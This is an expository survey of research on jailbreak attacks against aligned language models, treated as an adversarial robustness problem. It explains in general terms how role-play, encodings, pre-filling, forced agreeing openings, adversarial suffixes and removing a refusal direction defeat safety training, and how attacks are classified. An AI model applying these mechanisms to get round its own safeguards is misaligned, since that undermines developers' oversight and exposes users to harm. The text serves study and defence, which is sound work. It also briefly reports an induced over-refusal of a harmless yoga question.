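# Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models as a Robustness Problem

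## What a jailbreak is and why it is treated as a robustness problem

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that makes an aligned language model produce output its policy forbids. An aligned model is one its developer has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Users found the first jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. Researchers have since made the search for jailbreaks a branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of how learned systems behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. A system that keeps working under such inputs is robust. Much of the research on jailbreaks is about how robust a model's refusals are and how developers could strengthen them.

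### From next-token prediction to refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of internet text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well. The model thus learns to imitate the text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that a pretrained model follows instructions poorly, probably because web text contains few instructions paired with answers, and that it reproduces the toxicity and profanity of its training text.

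Safety training comes next, and the US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Developers first train the model further on a small set of exemplary answers. People then compare alternative responses, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the second model. The last two steps are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If people prefer a refusal to bomb-making instructions, this training makes refusal more probable. It does not delete what the model learned in pretraining, which is why NIST describes attackers as trying to recover capabilities that safety training had curbed.

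### The formal definition

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, define a jailbreak in four steps. Take an aligned model M, which turns prompts into responses, and a harmful request p that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to the request and so obtains a new prompt, T(p). The model answers it with the response M(T(p)). A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then receives a response and a request and returns true if the response fulfils the request's malicious intent. The attack succeeds if

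Judge( M(T(p)), p ) = true.

The judge receives the original request p, not the disguised prompt T(p), because the transformation may have obscured the intent. Suppose p asks for a dangerous chemical synthesis and T(p) asks for a short story about a chemist. If the model replies with a story containing no chemistry, it has complied with T(p), but the attacker has gained nothing. A judge given only T(p) would tend to return true, while one given p can correctly return false.

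Other definitions leave the request out. In their 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues counted an input X as harmful if isToxic(Gen(X)) was true, where Gen(X) is the model's output and isToxic checks for words from a fixed list. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. To account for this, they also gave a version that requires the probability of toxic output to exceed a threshold ε. The word list made scoring easy but sometimes wrong. One model swore, then said it was joking and offered polite help, and the test still counted the attack as a success. Every attack success rate therefore depends on the judge used to score the outputs, which can make errors.

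### Prompt injection and altered weights

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, whereas in prompt injection the user is honest and a third party hijacks the user's system by planting instructions in material that the model will process, such as an email or a web page. Willison (2024), a software developer who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually aim at generally harmful content, while injections aim at particular people, for instance by stealing their private data or sending messages in their name. NIST traces many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through one channel, so text that should only be data can act as an instruction.

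The terms for these attacks still overlap. NIST classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks" and reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user adds instructions to those of the application's designer, so one prompt can fall under both headings. For robustness, the useful distinction is whether the attacker has to hide the text. Jailbreakers can send anything because they type into their own conversation, while someone who plants text in another person's email may have to keep it inconspicuous.

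The definition also assumes that M stays fixed. Anyone who can change a model's weights, because the developer has either published them or sells further training as a service, can train the refusals away. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention. Xu and colleagues limit their survey to attackers who can only write prompts, excluding both fine-tuning circumvention and pre-filling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's response.

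### Threat models

A claim that a defence works means little without a description of the attacker it works against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, asks for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. This is partly for a scientific reason, because without a threat model either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one would.

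Nasr and colleagues describe three common levels of attacker knowledge and access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can observe its internal states and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. An attacker who has black-box access with output scores cannot see inside the model, but each query returns the probabilities of the possible tokens. The weakest attacker has black-box access with text only, like an ordinary chatbot user. With scores, an attacker can sometimes tell that a prompt has brought the model closer to complying even though the visible response is still a refusal. An attacker with text alone has to work from the wording of the response, or develop the prompt on a different model and hope it also works on the target, which is called transfer.

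The chat format further limits the attacker. The application wraps each message in special markers and ends the prompt with a marker that opens the model's turn. The attacker controls only the text inside the user's messages, and so never controls the last tokens before the response begins. Carlini and colleagues included this limit in the tests for their 2023 study. Earlier researchers had let attackers write right up to the start of the response, which makes the attack much easier.

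Testers assume by convention that the attacker knows how the defence works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after the author who stated it in 1883. The defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues requires that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker who queries the system be unable to extract it. Fresh random numbers for every query meet both conditions, but a single random offset that the defender adds to every output does not, because the attacker can work it out by subtraction.

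The principle implies that a defence must be tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of that defence. Older attacks may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adjusted them to it. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. These assumptions deliberately give the attacker more knowledge and computing power than most real users have, because robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

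### Adversarial examples and worst-case robustness

The framework comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and it was usually too slight for a person to notice. One well-known network labelled a series of slightly altered photographs as ostriches. The paper named these altered images adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate data.

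These inputs are rare, and random testing misses them. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the classifier still recognized about half. Changes less than a tenth as large, but chosen by search, reduced its accuracy to zero. A model can therefore perform well on average even though almost every input has a very similar one on which it fails.

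Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a precise requirement. Fix a set S of changes that the attacker may make. For images, S might contain every alteration that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε. A classifier f is robust at an image x with true label y if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S.

The important word is "every". To train towards this condition, Mądry and colleagues replaced the usual average error with an average of worst cases:

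minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, E is the average over images and their labels, and L is the loss, which grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner problem, finding the most damaging allowed change, and the defender solves the outer one. If the worst-case loss is small enough, no allowed change can fool the model. Their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks tested. In *Position*, an essay on the state of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still regard even this restricted problem as largely unsolved.

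Carlini and colleagues called robustness a "negative goal" in the 2019 guide, since the defender has to show that no attack exists. Random testing cannot show this, because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A certificate, which is a proof covering every allowed input, would show that no attack exists. Without one, the best evidence is that strong attackers have tried hard and failed.

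### From images to aligned models

The 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues applied this question to aligned models. It replaced the wrong label with harmful output, and the small change to a picture with text that the attacker adds to a conversation. The condition becomes that M(x) is harmless for every prompt x in the allowed set.

The first experiment measured how often two existing search methods, which could alter up to 30 tokens, made a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better method succeeded in at most 8% of attempts on Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training, and in 61% on a related chat model without safety training. Vicuna's lower rate could mean that it was robust or that the attacks were weak. To distinguish between these explanations, a second experiment used test problems on GPT-2, an older model, that had already been solved by brute force. The better method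 solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failures on Vicuna were poor evidence of robustness.

The result was much clearer for models that accept images along with text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the standard gradient methods apply, and the attack succeeded in every trial on every such model in the study. The paper conjectured that better text attacks would work as well on text-only models.

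Those models were small and dated from 2023, and the conjecture has since largely come true. In March 2025, NIST listed gradient-guided searches for adversarial text among the known techniques, including searches whose results transfer from open models to closed ones. But text is still harder to attack with gradients than images are. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues called gradient methods for text unreliable and recommended searching over wordings directly.

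### Where the analogy strains

Limiting the size of the change to an image ensures that the right answer stays the same. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, but an attacker who may repaint the picture can draw a dog, and "dog" is then correct. Text has no natural equivalent limit, because one added "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Rando and colleagues see a deeper difference, which is that an output is forbidden whatever prompt led to it, so there is no reason to keep the attacker close to any particular starting text.

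Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already objected to the field's interest in small changes to inputs. They considered an input adversarial if an adversary supplied it. They ordered attackers by their constraints, from those who must make changes nobody notices to those who can submit anything. A malware author falls in between and can rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its damage. A jailbreaker is in much the same position and can use any wording that gets the original request fulfilled.

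An allowed set that contains every possible text also contains trivial attacks, such as pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it. Read literally, the formal definition could count that as a success, although the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues give this example to show that the field has no agreed standard for which prompts are valid attacks.

Harmful text is also harder to label than images. People readily agree on which photographs show cats, but they have no comparable test for whether text is harmful. Early researchers searched responses for fixed phrases, and most now ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues call this circular because it leaves the unsolved problem of defining harm to a second model. Using human judges doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone without the relevant expertise often cannot tell whether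 instructions for a bomb would work.

The wording of a request sometimes doesn't show whether it is harmful. A nurse, a novelist and a poisoner may use identical words to ask which combination of medicines stops the heart. The formal definition starts from a request already labeled harmful, but a deployed model has to classify requests before it can refuse any, and it usually cannot check who is asking. Some of the earliest handwritten jailbreaks falsely claimed a legitimate purpose. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only requests that almost nobody could make innocently, but their results then provide little evidence about the many ambiguous requests, where a stricter policy turns away honest users.

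### Why this may make progress harder

Rando and colleagues argue that these differences make jailbreaks harder to solve and harder to evaluate than adversarial attacks on image classifiers, on which a decade of work had already brought slow progress. Against an image classifier, an attacker maximises a known loss by following its gradient, and this automated search finds stronger attacks than a person could devise. No such loss function exists for harmfulness, so researchers substitute a proxy, typically the probability that the response opens with words of agreement. They then have to search over discrete tokens, where gradients are a poor guide. People still find stronger jailbreaks than the automated methods do. A defender therefore has no dependable way to generate the worst case for training or testing. Robustness is also harder to prove, because the classic certified defences depended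 on a bounded set of changes.

Defences are also hard to evaluate. A defence that refuses every request is safe but useless, so testers have to measure helpfulness across an open-ended range of tasks. If the defence is an output filter similar to the judge that scores responses, the two will tend to miss the same harmful responses, and the defence will score better than it should. Many of the most important models are also closed, and their developers change them without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat an earlier experiment.

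One objection that Rando and colleagues address is that jailbreaks should be an easier problem than attacks on classifiers, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to keep giving right answers. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are noticeably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attempts but see little improvement in the worst case, and add that weak evaluations make either trend hard to measure.

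The strongest objection is that the field has merely moved from toy problems to real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues asked for something close to this in 2018, when they complained that the neatly defined problem of small input changes matched no actual security concern. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real danger is worthwhile even where nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific progress, however, they want narrow problems with exact rules. A limit on how many tokens an attacker may add would define one such problem. A model that passed this test could still fail against a prompt written from scratch, but the test is worth running because a model that fails under tight limits will almost certainly fail without them. Carlini and colleagues made the same argument for images in their 2019 guide.

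## Why safety training leaves gaps

Safety training works well on plain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested two leading models on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 refused 94% of the undisguised requests, and Claude v1.3 refused them all. But when the requests were rewritten in 28 different ways, each model answered at least one version of every request. The paper traced these failures to two faults in training. The models are long out of date, but researchers still start from the same two causes. Others have since looked inside smaller open models to find out what a refusal consists of.

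### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These goals are usually compatible, but some prompts make them conflict, so that the rest of the training makes a refusal very unlikely. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. One of their attacks asked the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and the model has learned to follow such instructions. Once the reply has begun that way, the model is unlikely to refuse, because refusals rarely follow enthusiastic agreement in the pretraining text.

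To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the enthusiastic opening with a neutral greeting. The attack then worked on two of the 32 requests on GPT-4, down from seven. Another attack, which used instructions to avoid the usual wording of refusals, worked on eight requests, but on none when the researchers reversed the instructions. The numbers are small, but both comparisons suggest that the content of the added instructions mattered, not just their presence.

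Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can read a form of input in which it was never trained to refuse. This can happen because pretraining text is far more varied than the examples in safety training. Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in a standard encoding that computers use to send data as text. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered about a third of the requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the input.

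Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. The usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so training always has to balance safety against what the model learned in pretraining. More capable models can also read more kinds of input, and safety training would have to cover each one. Wei and colleagues therefore called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the underlying model. Their evidence for the two causes was indirect, since neither company had published its model's weights or training data.

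Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added a third cause, which they call lack of robustness. Safety training includes too few examples of the relevant kind of harmful request, so a small change to the request can make the model answer. Of the three causes, this is the closest to adversarial examples in image classification. It differs mainly in degree from mismatched generalisation, where safety training includes no such examples.

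### Where familiar jailbreaks fit

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. Wei and colleagues classify this as a case of competing objectives, because such prompts contain many detailed instructions and often dictate how the reply should begin. Persuasion also belongs in this category. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a claimed educational or research purpose, which gives the model more reason to help without changing the request.

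Encodings are the standard example of mismatched generalisation, but rarely used languages raise the same problem. Pretraining data may contain enough of a language for a model to answer questions in it, while the safety training data contains little or none. Wei and colleagues list translation among the ways of disguising a request that a model can often understand but does not refuse as it would the original.

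Role-play attacks, however, probably exploit gaps in training coverage as well as a conflict between goals. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. If these attacks depended only on a conflict between goals, more training examples would probably not have stopped them so completely. The training also led Claude to refuse a harmless request presented in the same role-play format. It did not stop other kinds of attack, and at least one of those still succeeded on each request.

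Attackers can also exploit both causes at once. The most effective single prompt design in the 2023 tests combined several techniques and worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4, while most simple techniques worked on fewer than half. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* applies the same idea to newer training methods. It hypothesizes that a model may resist each of several techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because its safety training included nothing like the combination.

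### Refusals a few tokens deep

Both causes concern the data and goals of training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) instead studied how safety training had changed a model's output. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared the aligned versions of two open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the pretrained versions.

They took 330 harmful requests and produced a harmful answer to each with a jailbroken model. For a request x and answer y, they gave both versions the request together with the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared the probabilities that each assigned to the next token:

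D(k) = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) ).

Here π stands for a model's probabilities and y_<k for the tokens before position k. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. D(k) was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much lower afterwards, whereas it would have stayed high if safety training had made harmful content improbable throughout. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the pretrained model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

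An extreme case shows how such a model can look safe. The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can reduce this product to zero by lowering only the first probability, even if the second stays at one. The model then never gives the harmful answer in ordinary testing, but it will complete the answer if anything causes the first token to appear.

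Two experiments support this reading. In one, the researchers made pretrained Llama and Gemma models, which had no safety training, begin their responses with a stock refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the share of harmful responses from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. To pass a safety test, a model therefore needs to learn little more than how to begin a refusal. The other experiment tested pre-filling, which makes a model's response open with chosen text. Without it, the aligned Llama model almost never answered the harmful requests. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model produced harmful output for 42% of them when its response opened with five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57% when it opened with forty.

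Qi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut arises because people who write example responses do not start to explain how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, so once these reliably open with a refusal, training has almost no harmful continuations left to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) later identified a further reason, both concluding that the gradients that adjust the weights are concentrated on the early tokens. The rest of a refusal follows almost automatically from its opening, so it gives the model little to learn.

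*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow, but the depth depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in a staged order nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, on average across three models.

The finding also concerns only what a model outputs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful responses with the markers that normally open the model's turn, and read the model's internal state at those markers. The further the response had gone, the more clearly these states distinguished harmful text from harmless. Information about harm was thus still present at depths where it no longer had much effect on the next token.

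### One direction or several

As a model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

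Their method was to average the activations for 128 harmful instructions, average them again for 128 harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They calculated r at every layer for each chat marker after the user's message, then used separate prompts to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best. To test whether refusal depended on this direction, they removed the component along r from every activation. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now answered many of them. To test whether the direction could cause refusal by itself, they added r while the models processed harmless instructions. The models began refusing these too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most scores for knowledge and reasoning, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

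How much the direction controlled refusal varied between models. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% of 159 test requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the conversation), but to only 4% with its default system prompt. Something besides this direction could therefore still produce a refusal in Llama 2. Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to close to 80% of requests with or without a system prompt.

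Arditi and colleagues also connected the direction to a jailbreak that works through the prompt alone. They appended a string found by automated search to 128 harmful instructions and ran them through a small Qwen model. The activations along r dropped to about the level of harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length left them high. The parts of the model that contributed most to r had shifted their attention from the instruction to the appended string. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one string on one model.

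A year later, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that the direction was not unique. They searched with gradients for any direction that raised the probability of refusal when added and stopped refusals when removed, without much effect on harmless requests. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of all the combinations

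λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. The largest cones that worked in all the models had five dimensions.

Several directions could still belong to one mechanism, because removing one in an early layer can weaken another in a later layer even when the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, that removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly passed this test and still controlled refusal. In a small Gemma model, removing four of these together worked better than removing the single direction found by Arditi's method. But the search trained every direction towards the same target responses, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

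*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a different direction for each. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. One direction is often enough to switch refusal off, as the 2024 paper found, but it is not the whole mechanism.

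### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represented refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining models' mistakes. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat markers. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answers. For harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, the activations shifted from resembling those for harmless requests to resembling those for harmful ones.

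Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model had simply revised its assessment of harm between the two points. They took a direction for harmfulness from the first point and a direction for refusal from the second, then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for harmful requests and "No" for harmless ones. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed it from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a stronger signal of harm should do. The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

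Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. This helps reconcile two results discussed in the 2024 paper. In the paper's own test, adversarial strings strongly suppressed the refusal direction, but in earlier work it cited, such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if harmfulness and refusal are separate.

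### How jailbreak prompts differ inside the model

The experiments on directions mostly compare harmful requests with harmless ones. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, instead compared jailbreak prompts with benign prompts in eight open models. Three were pretrained models without safety training (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), and three were versions of these trained to follow instructions. The other two were a Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its refusals and Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture. For each layer, they compressed the activations into 20 underlying patterns and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

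The classifiers did well on all eight models, from early layers onwards. Activations were similar in size on average for both kinds of prompt, and the differences were confined to particular layers and positions. Attention also shifted towards certain instruction tokens, without general disruption.

The researchers then tried to use the trace to stop jailbreaks in the Llama model without refusals. For each prompt, they skipped the layers where the classifier found strong signs of a jailbreak. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 no longer produced a harmful response, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal one. Broken or repetitive text counted as a success on the jailbreak prompts, so the 78 are not all refusals. Most of the 22 failures were role-play or persona prompts.

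These results provide only limited evidence about safety training. The trace also appeared in pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, so it cannot simply be a sign of suppressed refusal. The jailbreak prompts were mainly handwritten and full of personas and rules, and the comparison did not include plain harmful requests, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise a style of writing. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test strings found by automated search, and they caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt differ does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

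### Testing the explanations against each other

The two causes proposed in 2023 suggest different patterns of activation. If a disguise works because the model has never connected that form of input with harm, the harmfulness signal should be weak. If it works because another goal outweighs safety, the harmfulness signal should stay strong while the refusal signal falls. Persuasion fits the second pattern. In tests on the open model Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues identified 75% of successful persuasion prompts as harmful from the harmfulness signal alone. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal before the model produces its first token, and that different classes of attack fall into separate regions when plotted by the two signals. One would expect this separation if attacks succeed in at least two ways, but it does not show that the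 regions match the two causes.

Shallow alignment explains why pre-filling works and why automated searches are so effective when they aim only for a response that begins with agreement. It also predicts that sampling many responses to the same request will sometimes produce a harmful one, since a single unusual opening can be enough. It does not explain why a model begins by agreeing to an encoded request when it refuses the plain version, which requires an account of how the model processes the prompt.

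The refusal directions supply part of such an account, but prompts may not be able to reach every direction that researchers can manipulate inside the model. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this for one of their independent directions by searching for strings that would suppress it. The strings they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Directions alone still do not predict which wordings will work. In role-play, the character may matter more than the request. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) concludes that refusal depends on the persona the model has taken on. Languages are another weak point because researchers first demonstrated the single direction in English, as *Minionese* (2026) notes.

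Finding a component that controls some refusals shows that refusal is partly modular in the models studied, but not that safety is a thin filter on top of an otherwise unchanged model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against that broader conclusion.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The explanations remain useful for larger models, but size complicates them. The single refusal direction worked in models of up to 72 billion weights. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported refusal cones of more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions. The experiment did not test whether this makes them harder to jailbreak with a prompt. Studies of activations need access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes almost entirely from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

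Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so their first tokens are usually deliberation, and a refusal cannot depend only on how the output begins. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. When they pushed its activations away from refusal but kept its original chain of thought, only 39% of refusals turned into answers. With the chain of thought deleted, 70% did. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under the same push, 94% did, and about half of that effect persisted through the new text after the push had ended. The written reasoning thus stores part of the decision, which can protect a refusal against interference with the activations but also gives an attacker another target.

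*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks the refusal signal throughout a model's reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the signal dropped abruptly at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. In Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, which did better, the signal dropped little or not at all, and sometimes rose.

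## How attacks are classified

Researchers trace jailbreaks to a few causes but have published dozens of ways to produce them. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 272 papers on attacks, defences and ways of testing them, collected by May 2026. Some researchers sort attacks by what the attacker needs and does, others by the weakness the attack exploits, so the same attack can fall into quite different classes. The choice matters because people use the classes to decide which attacks to test and which defences to expect to work.

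### The axes

The simplest way to sort attacks is by a few facts about each one, starting with the attacker's access to the target model, which limits everything else. Of the 34 published attacks that Xu and colleagues list, six need the target's weights and gradients, three need a surrogate (a model the attacker controls and uses in place of the target for part of the work), and 25 need only black-box access. Hong and colleagues use the term "gray-box" for attackers who also see limited signals such as token probabilities.

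Attacks also differ in the level at which they change the text. Token-level attacks add, replace or reorder individual tokens, and often produce text that makes no sense to a person. Prompt-level attacks rewrite the whole request, usually in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues note that prompt-level attacks tend to need fewer queries and less computation for each attempt. Peláez-González and colleagues also distinguish attacks that alter the request from those that leave it intact and append new text, and they record separately whether the result is readable.

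Attacks also differ in how much feedback they need. Some send one fixed prompt, while others use each response to choose the next prompt. Feedback helps an attacker find a prompt that works, but it requires repeated queries, which a provider may notice. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng), a survey of 43 attacks, therefore counts a single query as an advantage for an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

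Whether an attack uses feedback is separate from how many turns it takes. An attacker may use feedback from a hundred attempts but start a new conversation for each, so every attempt is single-turn. A multi-turn attack depends on earlier exchanges in the same conversation. Hong and colleagues describe two forms, in which the attacker either spreads the request over messages that each look harmless or makes every message go slightly further than the last. A filter that examines one message at a time can miss both.

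Attack prompts range from those people write by hand to those a program produces without help. In many attacks, a person devises the strategy and a language model writes the prompt. Xu and colleagues also record how many different prompts an attack can produce for one request, from fewer than ten to more than a hundred. They observe that strategies designed by people tend to reuse the same patterns, which makes the prompts easier to detect.

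The last axis is the medium. Peláez-González and colleagues divide each of their classes into text attacks and image attacks. They expect new media to widen the gaps in safety training, because developers can collect pretraining data automatically but have to produce much of the safety data by hand. Zhou and colleagues exclude image attacks because these exploit components that text-only models lack, such as the one that converts images into a form the language model can process.

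### Seven mechanism classes

Xu and colleagues also assign each attack to one of seven classes, according to the mechanism it mainly relies on:

- Score-guided attacks use token probabilities, gradients or similar signals to choose inputs that make a forbidden response more likely.
- Shuffling attacks make small changes to the surface of the text, such as reordering it or adding separators, while keeping it intelligible to people.
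- Model-written attacks rely on another language model to write, paraphrase or refine the prompts.
- Multi-turn attacks steer the target gradually over several messages.
- Flaw-based attacks exploit a specific weakness of the model, such as poor handling of some languages.
- Strategy-based attacks rely on a manipulative approach designed by people, for instance persuasion or a misleading scenario.
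- Template-based attacks start from complete prompts and search through many variations of them.

The score-guided and model-written classes are defined by how the attacker finds a prompt, the multi-turn class by the form of the conversation, and the flaw-based class by the target itself. An attack can therefore meet several definitions, in which case Xu and colleagues classify it by its dominant mechanism. Score-guided, strategy-based and model-written attacks make up 23 of the 34, while the template-based class contains only one. That attack uses a language model to vary its templates, so it could also count as model-written.

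Giving each attack a single label suits the purpose of the scheme, which is to compare the main kinds of attack in one benchmark. Xu and colleagues chose 13 attacks to test so that every class had at least one representative. To do this, they needed to know what each attack mainly relies on, and a complete list of the techniques each one uses would have made the choice harder.

### Three schemes with other purposes

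Hong and colleagues consider it essential to list every technique an attack uses, because labelling it only by the dominant one hides combinations. They built three linked taxonomies and gave each method every label that applied. The taxonomy of attacks first separates those that use only the model's public interface from those that need access to its internals, then lists techniques. It is broader than Xu's and includes retraining or editing the model. The taxonomy of defences separates detection, which flags an attack, from mitigation, which intervenes to neutralise it, then records where each defence acts. The third taxonomy lists nine kinds of vulnerability in the target, such as relying too much on users' instructions or readily taking on a persona. With these labels, a reader can ask which techniques and weaknesses may explain a measured result, and whether a given defence acts at the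 right point.

Peláez-González and colleagues classify attacks by the gap in the model's training that let them succeed. They treat all the pretraining text as one large domain and score each text from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. Each of three gaps has its own region of this domain. Mismatched generalisation lies outside the part that safety training covers, competing objectives lie where the helpful and harmful examples overlap, and lack of robustness lies where harmful examples are sparse. A fourth class is for mixed attacks, which exploit at least two of these gaps. It contains ten published text attacks, two of which exploit all three.

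Within mismatched generalisation, the scheme separates attacks on the input from attacks on the output. If an attacker sends an unusual prompt, the provider can screen the prompt, the response or both. If the attacker pre-fills the response or changes how the software picks tokens, screening the prompt does little good, and the provider has to withhold those controls, which developers who publish a model's weights cannot do.

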